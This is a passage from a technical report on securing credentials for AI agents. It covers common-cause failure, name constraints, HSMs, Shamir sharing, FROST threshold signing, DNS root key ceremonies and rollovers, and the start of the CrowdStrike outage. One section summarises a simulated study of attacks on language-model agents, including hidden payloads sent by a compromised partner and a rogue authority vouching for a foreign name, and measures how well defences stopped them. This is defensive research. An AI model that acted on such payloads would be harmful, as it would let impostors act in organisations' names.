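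To reduce β, an airline would look for what Rausand and Lundteigen call coupling factors, which expose several components to the same cause of failure. Their examples include shared software, staff, procedures and physical location. Five agent authorities might share a cloud provider, a certificate-handling library or a signature algorithm such as Ed25519.

Choosing a value for β is hard. Rausand and Lundteigen describe two checklists for doing so. The one in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment, and an older one gives 30% to a design with the worst mark on every question. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) uses 5% as a realistic value, 20% for poor separation and 50% for a stressed scenario. With those three values, a three-of-five quorum would have a yearly compromise risk of about 0.05%, 0.2% and 0.5%, respectively.

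All of these values come from industrial equipment, and even there the evidence is thin. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about common causes. β could well be higher for theft than for equipment, because a capable attacker, unlike a storm, would look for a weakness that five authorities share.

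The model can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a common cause always affects every member of the group. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 551 of the 1,255 shared failures involved only two programs. A flaw that exposed the keys of two of five authorities would not defeat a quorum of three, although a thief would need only one more key.

An airline can't settle the matter by observation either. If a quorum really has a one in 100,000 chance of compromise each year, the airline would have to wait about 100,000 years on average to see one. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues similarly that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in N-version programming at very high levels of reliability. The one in a hundred million figure for an outage is therefore best read as a result of assuming independence,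 and an airline should plan for something much closer to βq.

### The average loss and the worst loss

Several authorities can also divide the agents among themselves instead of all vouching for the same ones. With a million agents, a single authority that is down for 8.8 hours a year causes 8.8 million agent-hours of outage. If ten equally reliable authorities each serve 100,000 agents, each causes 880,000 agent-hours of outage, and the total is the same.

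As with the 1,000 travel sites, sharing one authority changes the size of each loss but not the average loss. With ten independent authorities, at least one is down about 1% of the time, but each outage stops only a tenth of the agents, and it is practically impossible for all ten to fail at once. If 10% of outages have a common cause, all ten will be down together for about 53 minutes a year on average, a tenth of the downtime with a single authority.

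Dividing the agents is worthwhile if one large outage does more harm than ten small ones of the same total length. This is likely, because a traveller whose agent stops working can ask a friend's agent to book the flight, but only if the friend's agent uses another authority. But ten small authorities may each have less money for security and maintenance than one large one. If each were down twice as often, the average loss would double.

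Compromise is different, because dividing the agents confines the damage to a tenth of them only if sites reject credentials from any authority other than the one that serves the named agent. If sites accept all ten authorities for any name, a thief who steals one key can impersonate all million agents, including the 900,000 that other authorities serve. The chance of this in a year would be 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single authority.

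### Name constraints

A name constraint, written into an authority's own certificate, limits the names the authority can vouch for. Cooper defines it as a list of permitted names, excluded names or both, and an exclusion always overrides a permission. If Larkspur runs an authority with the constraint larkspur.example, that authority can vouch for booking.larkspur.example, because the constraint allows extra words on the left. It cannot vouch for larkspur-deals.example or for an agent of the airline.

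If five authorities can each vouch for any organisation, the theft of any one of their keys puts Larkspur's name at risk, and the chance of that is 4.9% a year. If each authority can vouch only for its own organisation, the chance falls to 1% a year, because only the theft of Larkspur's own key matters.

Name constraints work only if the site that checks the credential enforces them. Tweedale (2019) points out in *X.509 Name Constraints and FreeIPA* that nothing prevents an authority from issuing a certificate that violates its constraints. An authority limited to bobswidgets.com could sign a certificate for google.com, and software that doesn't check the constraints would accept it. Modern browsers enforce them strictly, but newer software for checking agents might not.

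Cooper's rules reduce this danger by requiring authorities to mark the constraint as critical. If software can't process a critical constraint on a type of name that appears in a certificate, it must reject the certificate. But a constraint on one type of name has no effect on a certificate that contains no name of that type, so a limit on domain names would not stop an authority from certifying an email address at another company. An airline that relies on domain constraints should therefore refuse any agent credential without a domain name.

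*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, from November 2026, contains the most direct test with agents. It simulated a federation of eight organisations, each with its own authority and a team of five agents, such as a registrar and a financial-aid office. The attack experiments used two of them. There were 14 attacks, and each attack ran in five wordings on five language models, three times each, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

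In one attack, a compromised partner organisation sent shared material with a hidden payload. When the other organisation had revoked the partner and the software refused all contact with it, 93% of these attempts failed, compared with 37% without this defence. The experiment counted the other five trials as successful attacks, but in four of them no judge had returned a verdict, so the defence may be better than 93%. However, it works only after somebody has discovered the compromise and revoked the partner.

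In another attack, an authority vouched for an organisation it did not own. The language models happened to refuse 75% of these requests without any defence, and checking the name constraint stopped all of them. That 25-point gain would not be convincing by itself, because results for attacks that no defence targeted also moved by 10 to 25 points between runs. But the check is done by ordinary code, which compares the issuer with the organisation's name and rejects any mismatch, whatever the language model would have done. The 75% would probably differ with other models, since the five tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were old or small by late 2026.

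The study was a simulation in a single computer process and did not examine availability under load. It therefore supports the claim that name constraints confine a compromise, but gives no evidence on whether a federation of authorities has fewer or shorter outages than a single authority.

Even if the constraint works perfectly, anyone who steals the signing key of Larkspur's authority can still create false Larkspur agents. A quorum would address this, but it needs several authorities that can vouch for the same name, and the constraint allows only one. Larkspur could get some of the benefit of both by keeping one authority and dividing its signing key among several holders.

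## Protecting and dividing the signing key

An authority that issues credentials all day needs a signing key its servers can use, and anyone who breaks into those servers may be able to use it too. The authority can limit the damage by keeping its most important key offline, storing keys in special hardware and requiring several people to cooperate. It can also divide a key so that no single person or machine holds all of it.

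### An offline root key

In a two-level system, the authority keeps its root key on equipment with no network connection, and relying sites hold the public half of that key as their trust anchor. A few times a year, the authority uses the root key to sign certificates for its issuing keys. The issuing keys stay online and sign the credentials of individual agents such as Larkspur's.

A thief who copies an issuing key can forge agents' credentials, but only within the limits in that key's certificate, such as an end date or a name constraint. The authority can revoke the certificate and use the root key to certify a new issuing key, while relying sites keep their existing trust anchor. If a thief copies the root key, every site needs a new anchor. The issuing key is more exposed than the root key, and keeping the root key offline does not protect it.

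The root of the domain name system works this way. Under DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, a key-signing key signs only the list of working keys, and a working key signs the records. IANA, the part of the internet body ICANN that manages the root, holds the key-signing key, and the company Verisign holds the working key, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.

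IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) says each signature on the list of working keys can be valid for at most 21 days. However, under the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), IANA gives Verisign a quarter's signatures at once, one for each ten-day slot. A thief who took both the working key and a fresh batch of signatures could misuse the key for about three months.

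### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds a key and signs messages with it. The server sends the HSM a message and gets back a signature, but never has access to the key.

An intruder who takes over the server can't copy the key out of the hardware security module (HSM), but they can still have the HSM sign messages for as long as they have access, as the intruder at DigiNotar did. The intruder can't forge more credentials once the authority shuts them out, but those already forged keep working until they expire or the authority finds and revokes them.

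A key that nobody can extract from its HSM is also hard to move to another one. In April 2023, the maker of IANA's HSMs was leaving the business, and the devices could not transfer a key to another vendor's model, according to an IANA statement reposted in *DNS security and key ceremonies*. IANA generated its next root key two weeks later as planned. It has since abandoned that key for one generated in April 2024, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. By then, its policy also covered HSMs from a second maker.

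### Separation of duties

An HSM will sign for anyone who has the means to activate it, so an authority has to make sure that no single person can activate it alone. IANA keeps its HSMs in one safe and the smartcards that activate them in another, and nobody may know both combinations. Each set of cards has its own deposit box, which normally opens only with two keys. A member of staff holds one, and an outside volunteer holds the other. Nobody may be alone in the room.

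These rules stop one dishonest or blackmailed employee, but not a group with a member in every necessary role or an organisation that decides to drill open its own safes.

### Secret sharing

An authority also needs a backup of its key in case its HSMs fail, but a complete copy would give thieves a second target. Secret sharing, which Shamir published in 1979, divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them can recover it.

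Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer, who creates the shares, picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and the shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11
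- f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11

Two points determine a line, so any two people can calculate f(0), the line's value at x = 0. The first and second people use 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The second and third use 3 × f(2) − 2 × f(3) = 6 − 10 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

One share reveals nothing about the secret. The first person knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 4, the slope would be 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so all remain equally likely. To require k shares instead of two, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line.

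With secret sharing, a thief who steals fewer than the k shares needed to rebuild the key learns nothing about it. But the dealer who splits the key has the whole key at the start and must delete it, and whoever combines the shares has the whole key again at the end. Malicious software on either person's computer could copy it. Secret sharing is good for a backup that the authority hopes never to use, but it is a poor way to protect a key that signs credentials every minute.

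### Threshold signing with FROST

Threshold signing avoids this weakness because the holders use their shares to sign without ever combining them. One such method is FROST, short for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in RFC 9591.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a family that includes Ed25519. The main part of such a signature is a number z:

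z = r + c × s

In the formula z = r + cs, s is the private key and r is a nonce, a random number that the signer uses once and keeps secret. The challenge c is a number computed from the message, the public key and a public commitment to r. Because the formula only multiplies s by c and adds r, several people can each compute a part of z, and someone else can add up the parts.

In the example above, the first two people recovered the secret by multiplying their shares by 2 and −1. Suppose they now want to sign a message whose challenge is 4, and they choose the nonces 5 and 9. Modulo 11:

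- The first sends 5 + 2 × 10 × 4 = 85, which is 8.
- The second sends 9 − 1 × 2 × 4 = 1.
- The sum is 9.

Someone with the whole key would use r = 5 + 9 = 14 and get 14 + 4 × 7 = 42, which is also 9 modulo 11. The two people have produced the same signature, but neither has learned the other's share, and no computer has held the whole key, 7.

The nonces hide the shares. If the first person reused the nonce 5 for a message with the challenge 5, the answer would be 6. Subtracting the two answers would remove the nonce and leave 9, which is 2 × 10 modulo 11, so an observer could work out the share.

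In its basic form, FROST uses a coordinator, who passes messages between the holders but has no secret information. The holders can also do without one by sending their messages directly to each other. Signing takes two rounds:

1. **Commitment.** Each holder generates two nonces and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each.
2. **Signature shares.** The coordinator sends every participating holder the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder checks that its own commitments are on the list, computes its part of the signature, sends it back and deletes the nonces.

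The coordinator then adds up the parts and should check the result against the public key before releasing it. The second nonce is meant to prevent a type of forgery that worked against earlier schemes. Each holder multiplies the second nonce by a number that depends on the message and everyone's commitments, which ties the holder's part to that signing session.

Relying sites need no changes, because an ordinary Ed25519 checker accepts the signature, but the holders need new software. Ordinary Ed25519 software derives its nonce from the key and the message, and Connolly and colleagues warn that doing this in FROST would let an attacker recover the key.

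A thief who controls the coordinator and k − 1 holders still can't forge a signature. With k holders the thief can, and FROST leaves some other dangers in place:

- Someone has to create the shares. If a dealer does it, the dealer's computer holds the whole key for a while. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, but RFC 9591 does not specify how.
- One participating holder can stop a signature by sending a bad share or not answering. The coordinator can identify a bad share and try again without that holder, and an additional protocol called ROAST deals with such failures.
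- FROST offers no protection against quantum computers, so dividing the key does not help if the signature algorithm itself fails.

### A DNS root key ceremony

IANA has published unusually complete records of how it uses its root key. It has two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and normally holds a key ceremony four times a year. A key-signing ceremony requires at least nine people:

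| Role | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Carries out the script and brings the staff key to the deposit boxes |
| Internal witness | 2 | Check that the administrator follows the script and record any deviation |
| Safe controller | 2 | Open one safe each |
| Crypto officer | 3 | Bring the outside keys to the deposit boxes that hold their cards |
| System administrator | 1 | Deals with equipment failures |

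IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, last revised in 2018, gives a longer minimum list, adding a second administrator, a security manager, an outside auditor and a representative of the organisation that runs the working key. IANA also tries to have at least four crypto officers present in case one can't take part.

Each site has seven crypto officers, who must be independent of IANA, ICANN and Verisign. Three of them insert their cards into the HSM one at a time. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the protection comes from having the card.

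The administrator loads Verisign's signing request from portable media. To confirm the request, a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read out its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, in person or over a speakerphone. Alternatively, the software can check that the request follows from the previous one. The HSM then signs, and the administrator exports the result and switches the HSM off. Before anyone leaves, the equipment and cards go back into sealed, tamper-evident bags and then into the safes.

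The ceremony of 12 November 2026 took place in Culpeper and was scheduled to last four and a half hours. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) lists materials including the planned script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, logs from the signing computer and the HSM, and the computer's operating system with a hash for checking it. When IANA destroyed two old HSMs in August, it published a certificate of destruction (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026).

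The publicity helps keep the key secure. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, explains in slides that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace the key if it detects an intrusion (Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*).

An HSM that requires cards from three of seven officers is not performing threshold signing, because it still contains the whole key. The cards only activate the key, so an attacker who defeated the HSM's tamper protection would not need any cards.

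IANA uses secret sharing for its backups. On its older type of HSM, a storage master key encrypts the backup copies of the root key, and seven other volunteers hold shares of that master key. Any five of them can rebuild the master key. They keep their shares in places such as bank deposit boxes and prove once a year that they still have them. A thief with five shares would also need an encrypted backup, and IANA keeps those in its own safes.

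### The ceremonies of February and April 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo tried to replace a safe's lock with a newer model but could not open the safe. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. IANA postponed a ceremony for the first time in ten years, according to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020).

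Opening the safe took about 20 hours of drilling over two days, partly because the drilling set off the lock's defences against burglars. The staff worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home before the work was finished. On 15 February IANA announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). The four-day delay did not interrupt DNSSEC, because the ceremony was to produce signatures that nobody needed until April.

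The pandemic caused more trouble for the next ceremony, on 23 April, because many of the crypto officers could no longer travel. They live around the world so that they can't easily conspire. Davies called this dispersal "your worst enemy" when you are recovering from such a threat. Domain Incite, a news site about domain names, reported that DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July without new signatures. The last resort was to ask network operators everywhere to switch the checks off.

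IANA considered using three officers' cards without the officers present, either by obtaining the keys to their deposit boxes or by drilling the boxes. Sergey Myasoedov replied on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) reported that the officers, suppliers and auditors were broadly supportive.

Four officers each gave their means of access to a different member of staff and followed the ceremony by video, where they could interject. Only seven people were on site, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and they produced nine months of signatures instead of three. IANA kept the later signatures locked away until they were due.

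Myasoedov had a point, since everyone in the room worked for IANA or ICANN. The episode also shows that the quorum only partly restrains IANA itself. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes if too few officers can come and time is short. Requiring the officers' consent therefore makes it difficult to misuse the key secretly, but the officers cannot stop an organisation that is willing to act openly.

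If FROST were used to divide the key among independent organisations, they could veto a signature, because the operator couldn't force access to shares it does not have. But if too many of them lost their shares, nobody could sign, and the authority would have to replace its trust anchor at every relying site.

### The cost of requiring more holders

IANA's policy is to be able to hold a key signing ceremony with 30 days' notice. In an emergency, it could hold one with as little as 48 hours' notice, according to *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*. If someone stole an agent authority's issuing key, 48 hours would be a long wait for the root key to certify a replacement.

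A higher threshold makes the wait longer. If each of seven holders has an even chance of being available within 48 hours, independently of the others, at least three will be available 77% of the time, but at least five only 23% of the time. The 77% is optimistic if holders have to travel, because a pandemic or an airline strike would keep many of them away at once.

An authority can reduce its need for emergency meetings by signing things in advance, as IANA did in 2020. It could, for example, prepare a revocation for each issuing key and lock it away. But anyone who stole the prepared revocation could shut down issuing, and signing further ahead leaves more signatures to steal.

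More sites would also make it easier to hold a ceremony, but each one is expensive and gives attackers another target. Davies, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, added that each site would stand unused for longer, giving an intruder more time to work unnoticed. He also asked whether IANA should rely less on physical distance and more on "logical sharing". FROST is one way to do that, since the holders of key shares can sign over a network without travelling. But their shares would then be on connected machines, which a thief could attack from anywhere.

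### One compromised computer

None of these measures protects the authority if the holders approve the wrong message. Suppose five holders each have a share of the authority's key, and three must sign. All of them review requests on the same internal website, which an intruder controls. The website shows a routine renewal for Larkspur's booking agent, with Larkspur's public key, but the file it sends for signing contains the intruder's key. Three honest holders approve it, and the intruder gets a valid credential in Larkspur's name without stealing any shares.

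FROST does not protect against this attack. It prevents a signature unless enough holders sign the message, and here enough of them did. The coordinator chooses the message in round two, so a compromised coordinator could do what the website did. Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check what they sign, so that they do not become "signing oracles" that sign anything they receive.

The quorum helps only if each holder reads the actual file on its own device and compares the public key with a copy obtained directly from Larkspur. Reading out the hash at a DNS ceremony serves the same purpose, because the Verisign representative has a separate copy of the request to check it against. This check catches a request altered on the way to the ceremony, but not a signing computer that displays one request and signs another. IANA publishes that computer's software so outsiders can inspect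 it, and anyone can examine the signatures afterwards.

People can do such checks four times a year, but an authority issuing thousands of agent credentials a day would have to let servers approve requests automatically. If all the holders' servers ran the same software, or looked up Larkspur's key in the same database, one intrusion could cause them all to approve a fraudulent request.

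## Replacing a trust anchor without cutting off those who rely on it

An authority eventually has to replace its root key, even if nobody steals it. *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) points out that the longer a key is in use, the longer an attacker has to break it. Replacing the key regularly also keeps the procedure and everyone's software working for when a replacement is urgent.

A key rollover is dangerous because every relying site has its own copy of the old public key. Suppose the authority switches to a new root key before the airline has updated its copy. The airline's software can't trace Larkspur's new credential back to a trust anchor, so it rejects the credential as if it were a forgery. Every other site that missed the change does the same. The authority can go back to the old key, but it can't update the sites' copies for them.

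The operators of the DNS root have changed its key twice, and their experience is the best available guide. The relying parties are validating resolvers, the servers that look up domain names for users and check the DNSSEC signatures. Internet providers run many of them. If a resolver has the wrong root key, its users can't reach websites by name.

### Publish, wait, switch, revoke, remove

Most resolver software can learn a new root key automatically under RFC 5011, an internet standard from 2007. Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, describe the procedure:

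1. **Publish.** IANA adds the new key to the root's list of keys, and the old key signs the list.
2. **Wait.** A resolver that sees the new key starts a 30-day timer. It accepts the key as a trust anchor only if the key stays on the list throughout.
3. **Switch.** The new key starts signing the list and the old key stops. A resolver without the new key begins to fail when its stored copy of the list expires, which takes up to 48 hours.
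4. **Revoke.** IANA marks the old key as revoked, and resolvers that see the mark stop trusting it.
5. **Remove.** IANA takes the old key off the list.

The 30-day wait protects resolvers from a thief who has the old key. To add a trust anchor of their own, the thief has to keep the genuine list from reaching the resolver for a month, whereas without the wait they could add one immediately by signing a single false list. But the wait also delays an honest operator who needs to replace a stolen key quickly.

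| Step | First rollover | Second rollover |
|---|---|---|
| New key appears in the root | 11 July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers begin to trust it under RFC 5011 | 10 August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
| New key starts signing | 11 October 2018, a year late | 11 October 2026 |
| Revocation of the old key | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Removal of the old key | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |

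### The first rollover

The first root key dated from 2010, and its operators expected to replace it after five years. Planning began in 2013, stopped when the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of IANA, and resumed in 2015. The operators chose October 2017 for the switch. They thought that, at worst, it might leave 13% of internet users unable to look up domain names.

Those planning to replace the DNS root key had no way to see which resolvers were ready until April 2017, when RFC 8145 introduced a signal that resolvers send to the root servers to report which root keys they trust. Duane Wessels of Verisign, who started work on the signal in late 2015, wrote in CircleID (2017) that he had thought it was probably too late to affect the rollover planned for 2017.

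By September, about 1,300 addresses a day were sending these signals to the two root servers that Müller and colleagues monitored. About 8% of them still lacked the new key after the 30-day wait, and the share wasn't falling. ICANN postponed the switch on 27 September.

In early 2018 the share without the new key was higher still. To find out why, the researchers examined the other queries that one of the root servers had received from addresses without the new key. Many had sent only one signal and a handful of other queries, often for the website of the same VPN provider. The provider's Android app contained its own resolver software and a file with only the old key. After the researchers contacted the provider in April, it updated its products, and the share fell back to about 8% by the middle of the year.

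ICANN then went ahead with the switch, although the share of unready addresses was about the same as the share that had made it stop in 2017. It now had a better idea of who was sending the signals, and the switch was estimated to affect few users.

The new key started signing on 11 October 2018. Müller and colleagues tracked 35,719 resolvers using about 10,000 measuring devices. Half of their measuring points had the newly signed list after 16 hours, and 99.5% had it after 48. One large European internet provider had refreshed its stored copy just before the switch so that it could spend two days watching how the switch affected others.

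During the switch, 970 resolvers that had been working correctly began to return errors, and 747 stopped checking signatures. Some of these changes probably had other causes. In 359 cases, a jump in requests for the root's keys suggested that the rollover was the cause, and 218 of those resolvers were back to normal within an hour. Another 138 took longer, typically more than 39 hours, and three did not recover while the researchers were watching. About 1% of the measuring points had no working resolver at some stage, mostly for an hour or less. The effect was worse for customers of the Irish provider Eir, who had an outage that the researchers attribute to the rollover on strong but indirect evidence.

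Nobody had predicted the later surge in requests for the root's keys. Two of the root servers normally received 15 million of these requests a day. The number rose to 75 million after the switch, passed 200 million within a day of the old key's revocation in January, and exceeded a billion in March. It dropped sharply when IANA removed the old key. The researchers traced part of the traffic to outdated resolver software, including a class exercise that a university had left running, and suspected two separate bugs.

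Trust in the old key also returned after IANA revoked it in January 2019. By the end of July, almost 39% of the addresses sending signals listed it as trusted. One cause was a version of the Ubuntu operating system that came with both keys. The revocation mark had to be visible to a computer for 30 days before the computer fully discarded the old key, so copies of Ubuntu installed after 20 February were too late to discard it. This did no harm, because IANA had retired the key in an orderly way and destroyed it. If a thief had held a copy, new computers would have continued to trust the thief. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend that, after a compromise, the revocation stay on the list until it is reasonably certain that systems have dropped the key.

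### The second rollover

The second rollover replaced the 2017 key with the one generated in April 2024. It kept the same algorithm, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes. IANA published the new key 21 months before the switch, compared with the three months originally planned for the first rollover.

By July 2026, more than 95% of reporting resolvers had the new key, according to ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) found that uptake followed almost the same curve as in the first rollover. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the 2010 key, seven years after it was revoked.

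ICANN nevertheless told administrators to check their resolvers by hand. A common fault is that the software lacks permission to write to the folder where it keeps its keys, so it can't save a new one. In a May talk to operators, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, Arends (2026) called the rollover "a planned, routine event" and said the operators' job was to make sure their resolvers followed it.

The switch took place at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. ICANN had also received reports of affected systems and was still assessing whether the rollover was the cause. It is too early to call the whole process a success, because the largest side effect of the previous rollover began when the old key was revoked, and this rollover's revocation is not due until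 January.

In future, IANA wants to replace the key every three years and publish each new key about two years before switching to it. The new key would then serve as a standby that IANA could bring into use early. But under the current timetable, resolvers will drop the 2017 key from 11 January 2027, and IANA plans to generate the next key on 30 April, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Until resolvers have learned the new key, they will trust only one root key, and IANA will have no standby if the one in use is stolen.

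### The limits of readiness signals

A readiness signal is good evidence that some software at an address has a certain key. It is much weaker evidence about how many people a switch would cut off, for several reasons:

- Each address counts once, whether it serves five million customers or a student's experiment.
- Several resolvers can share an address. Wessels and Arends saw addresses that reported the new key at some times and only the old one at others.
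- Other servers can pass signals on, which hides the resolver that has the problem.
- Anyone can fake the signals. Müller and colleagues found no sign that anyone had, but an attacker could use false signals to make an operator postpone a rollover it needs.
- Software that is too old to send signals doesn't appear in the figures at all, and it may well be the least likely to have the new key.

An alternative is to test resolvers from the user's side. Under RFC 8509, a user's computer can look up two specially named addresses, and the resolver's answers show whether it trusts a particular key. When Müller and colleagues tried this on 21,563 resolvers in 2019, almost 98% did not support the test.

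APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) used this kind of test to predict the damage, and separately estimated the damage afterwards by counting users behind validating resolvers. With around five million measurements a day, APNIC could look for providers whose users had lost validation or switched resolvers. The second measurement is closer to what an operator wants to know, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to switch keys.

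### Changing the algorithm

A new key of the same type works with resolvers' existing software, but a new algorithm may not, and the operator has to run the old and new algorithms together for a while.

The DNS root has used the RSA algorithm since 2010. ICANN plans to move it to ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve algorithm that produces shorter signatures and is now the recommended choice for DNSSEC. According to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026), the root will contain keys of both types for about two years. Preparations start in the second quarter of 2027 and the whole process takes about three years, so it should end around 2030.

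Carrying two signatures makes the root's answers longer. If an answer exceeds 1,232 bytes, a resolver may have to repeat its query over a slower type of connection. To save space, ICANN will shorten the RSA working key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. Critics objected that this cuts the key's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96, so an attack would need at least 65,000 times less work. ICANN replied that each working key is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short to break it with current capabilities.

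The order of the steps matters too. ICANN will publish the ECDSA signatures for a full quarter before it publishes the matching keys. If it published both at once, a resolver could learn the new key while it still had older records cached with only RSA signatures. A strict resolver might then reject those records because they lacked ECDSA signatures.

ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee asked why the two keys had to overlap for two years when RFC 5011 requires only 30 days. It suggested ending the overlap once enough resolvers reported the new key. ICANN answered that many resolvers depend on manual changes or software releases, which can take years, and that resolvers' reports had been too unstable in 2019 to use as a trigger. It accepted the committee's complaint that the plan had no criteria for extending a phase, and promised to publish some. The two positions are reasonably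 consistent, because a noisy measurement can justify a delay even if it can't establish that a switch is safe.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name the algorithms or describe the methods. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

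Both companies brought forward their own systems' switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had joined them in supporting the US government's call for a faster move.

This makes ICANN's plan look awkward, because ECDSA P-256 is not a post-quantum algorithm and the root would need another change of algorithm after the one that ends around 2030. Ed25519, which several agent identity schemes use, is not post-quantum either. Without the names of the affected algorithms, we can't tell whether they include RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519. ICANN's confidence in the shorter RSA key also dates from May and may need to be reassessed.

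A newer algorithm is not always stronger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk, but an authority that had adopted HAWK early would have had to replace its keys again.

### One algorithm behind several authorities

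Suppose the airline requires credentials from three of five authorities, and all five sign with Ed25519. Someone who could forge Ed25519 signatures could produce all five credentials using only the authorities' public keys. Adding more authorities that use Ed25519 would not prevent this.

Using different algorithms does help, if the airline distributes them carefully. With a quorum of k out of n, let m be the largest number of authorities that share an algorithm. Two conditions have to hold:

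m ≤ k − 1, so that breaking one algorithm does not produce enough forged credentials

m ≤ n − k, so that enough authorities remain once sites reject the broken algorithm

For three out of five, both conditions give m ≤ 2, so the five authorities need at least three algorithms between them, each based on different mathematics. ECDSA and Ed25519 count as one because both depend on the same kind of elliptic-curve problem.

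This works only if Larkspur collects separate credentials. A joint signature made by threshold signing uses a single algorithm, however many people hold shares of the key. If the airline accepts a credential from any one authority, using several algorithms reduces security, because an attacker can choose the weakest.

### Preparing an agent authority for a rollover

An agent authority should distribute a standby key from the start, so that every relying site has two trust anchors. Müller and colleagues recommend this arrangement, which was accidentally tested for a year without problems when the first DNS rollover was delayed. The standby should use a different algorithm from the active key. If both used Ed25519, the standby would help after a theft but not if Ed25519 itself were broken. In that case, the active key could not safely introduce a replacement either, because anyone able to forge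 its signatures could introduce one too.

Sites should get both keys through updates to their operating system or checking software, and not depend only on an automatic process like RFC 5011. Many websites run in containers, temporary software environments that lose their stored data when they restart. A site's server could take 30 days to adopt the new key, then restart and go back to the old one. Müller and colleagues saw this happen to some resolvers.

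The authority also needs to measure how widely sites have adopted the standby key, weighting each site by the number of agents that visit it. It could send a test agent to the sites with a credential that can be verified only with the standby key, and record which sites accept it. This tests whether a site can use the key, not just whether it has stored it. If agents make ten million visits a day and 0.5% of those are to sites that fail the test, switching keys would block about 50,000 visits a day until those sites were fixed.

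Finally, the authority should publish a **criterion for postponing** the switch before it sees the test results. For example, it could delay a routine switch by three months if the sites that fail the test a month beforehand account for more than 1% of visits. The rule needs an exception for a stolen key or a broken algorithm. ICANN could safely wait a year in 2017 because the old key was still secure, but a delay after a theft would leave every site open to impostors to avoid cutting off the few that weren't ready.

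## Releasing updates so that one error does not reach every site

An authority changes its root key every few years, but it far more often sends sites lists of approved agents, revocations and new versions of the checking software. Any of these updates can contain an error, and the system that lets the authority block a rogue agent at every site will also send the error to every site. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare ran distribution systems of this kind and have published detailed accounts of how those systems failed.

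### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the program, which go through long testing, and it sends out small files of detection rules, which contain only data, not program code, and can be released much faster.

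CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash through these steps:

1. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon added a template for rules about attacks that misuse the channels between Windows programs. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's build tools did not compare the two numbers.
2. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. The template also passed a stress test, and several rule files based on it worked on customers' machines.
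3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike issued two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
4. A validator checked the new file against the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the file passed.
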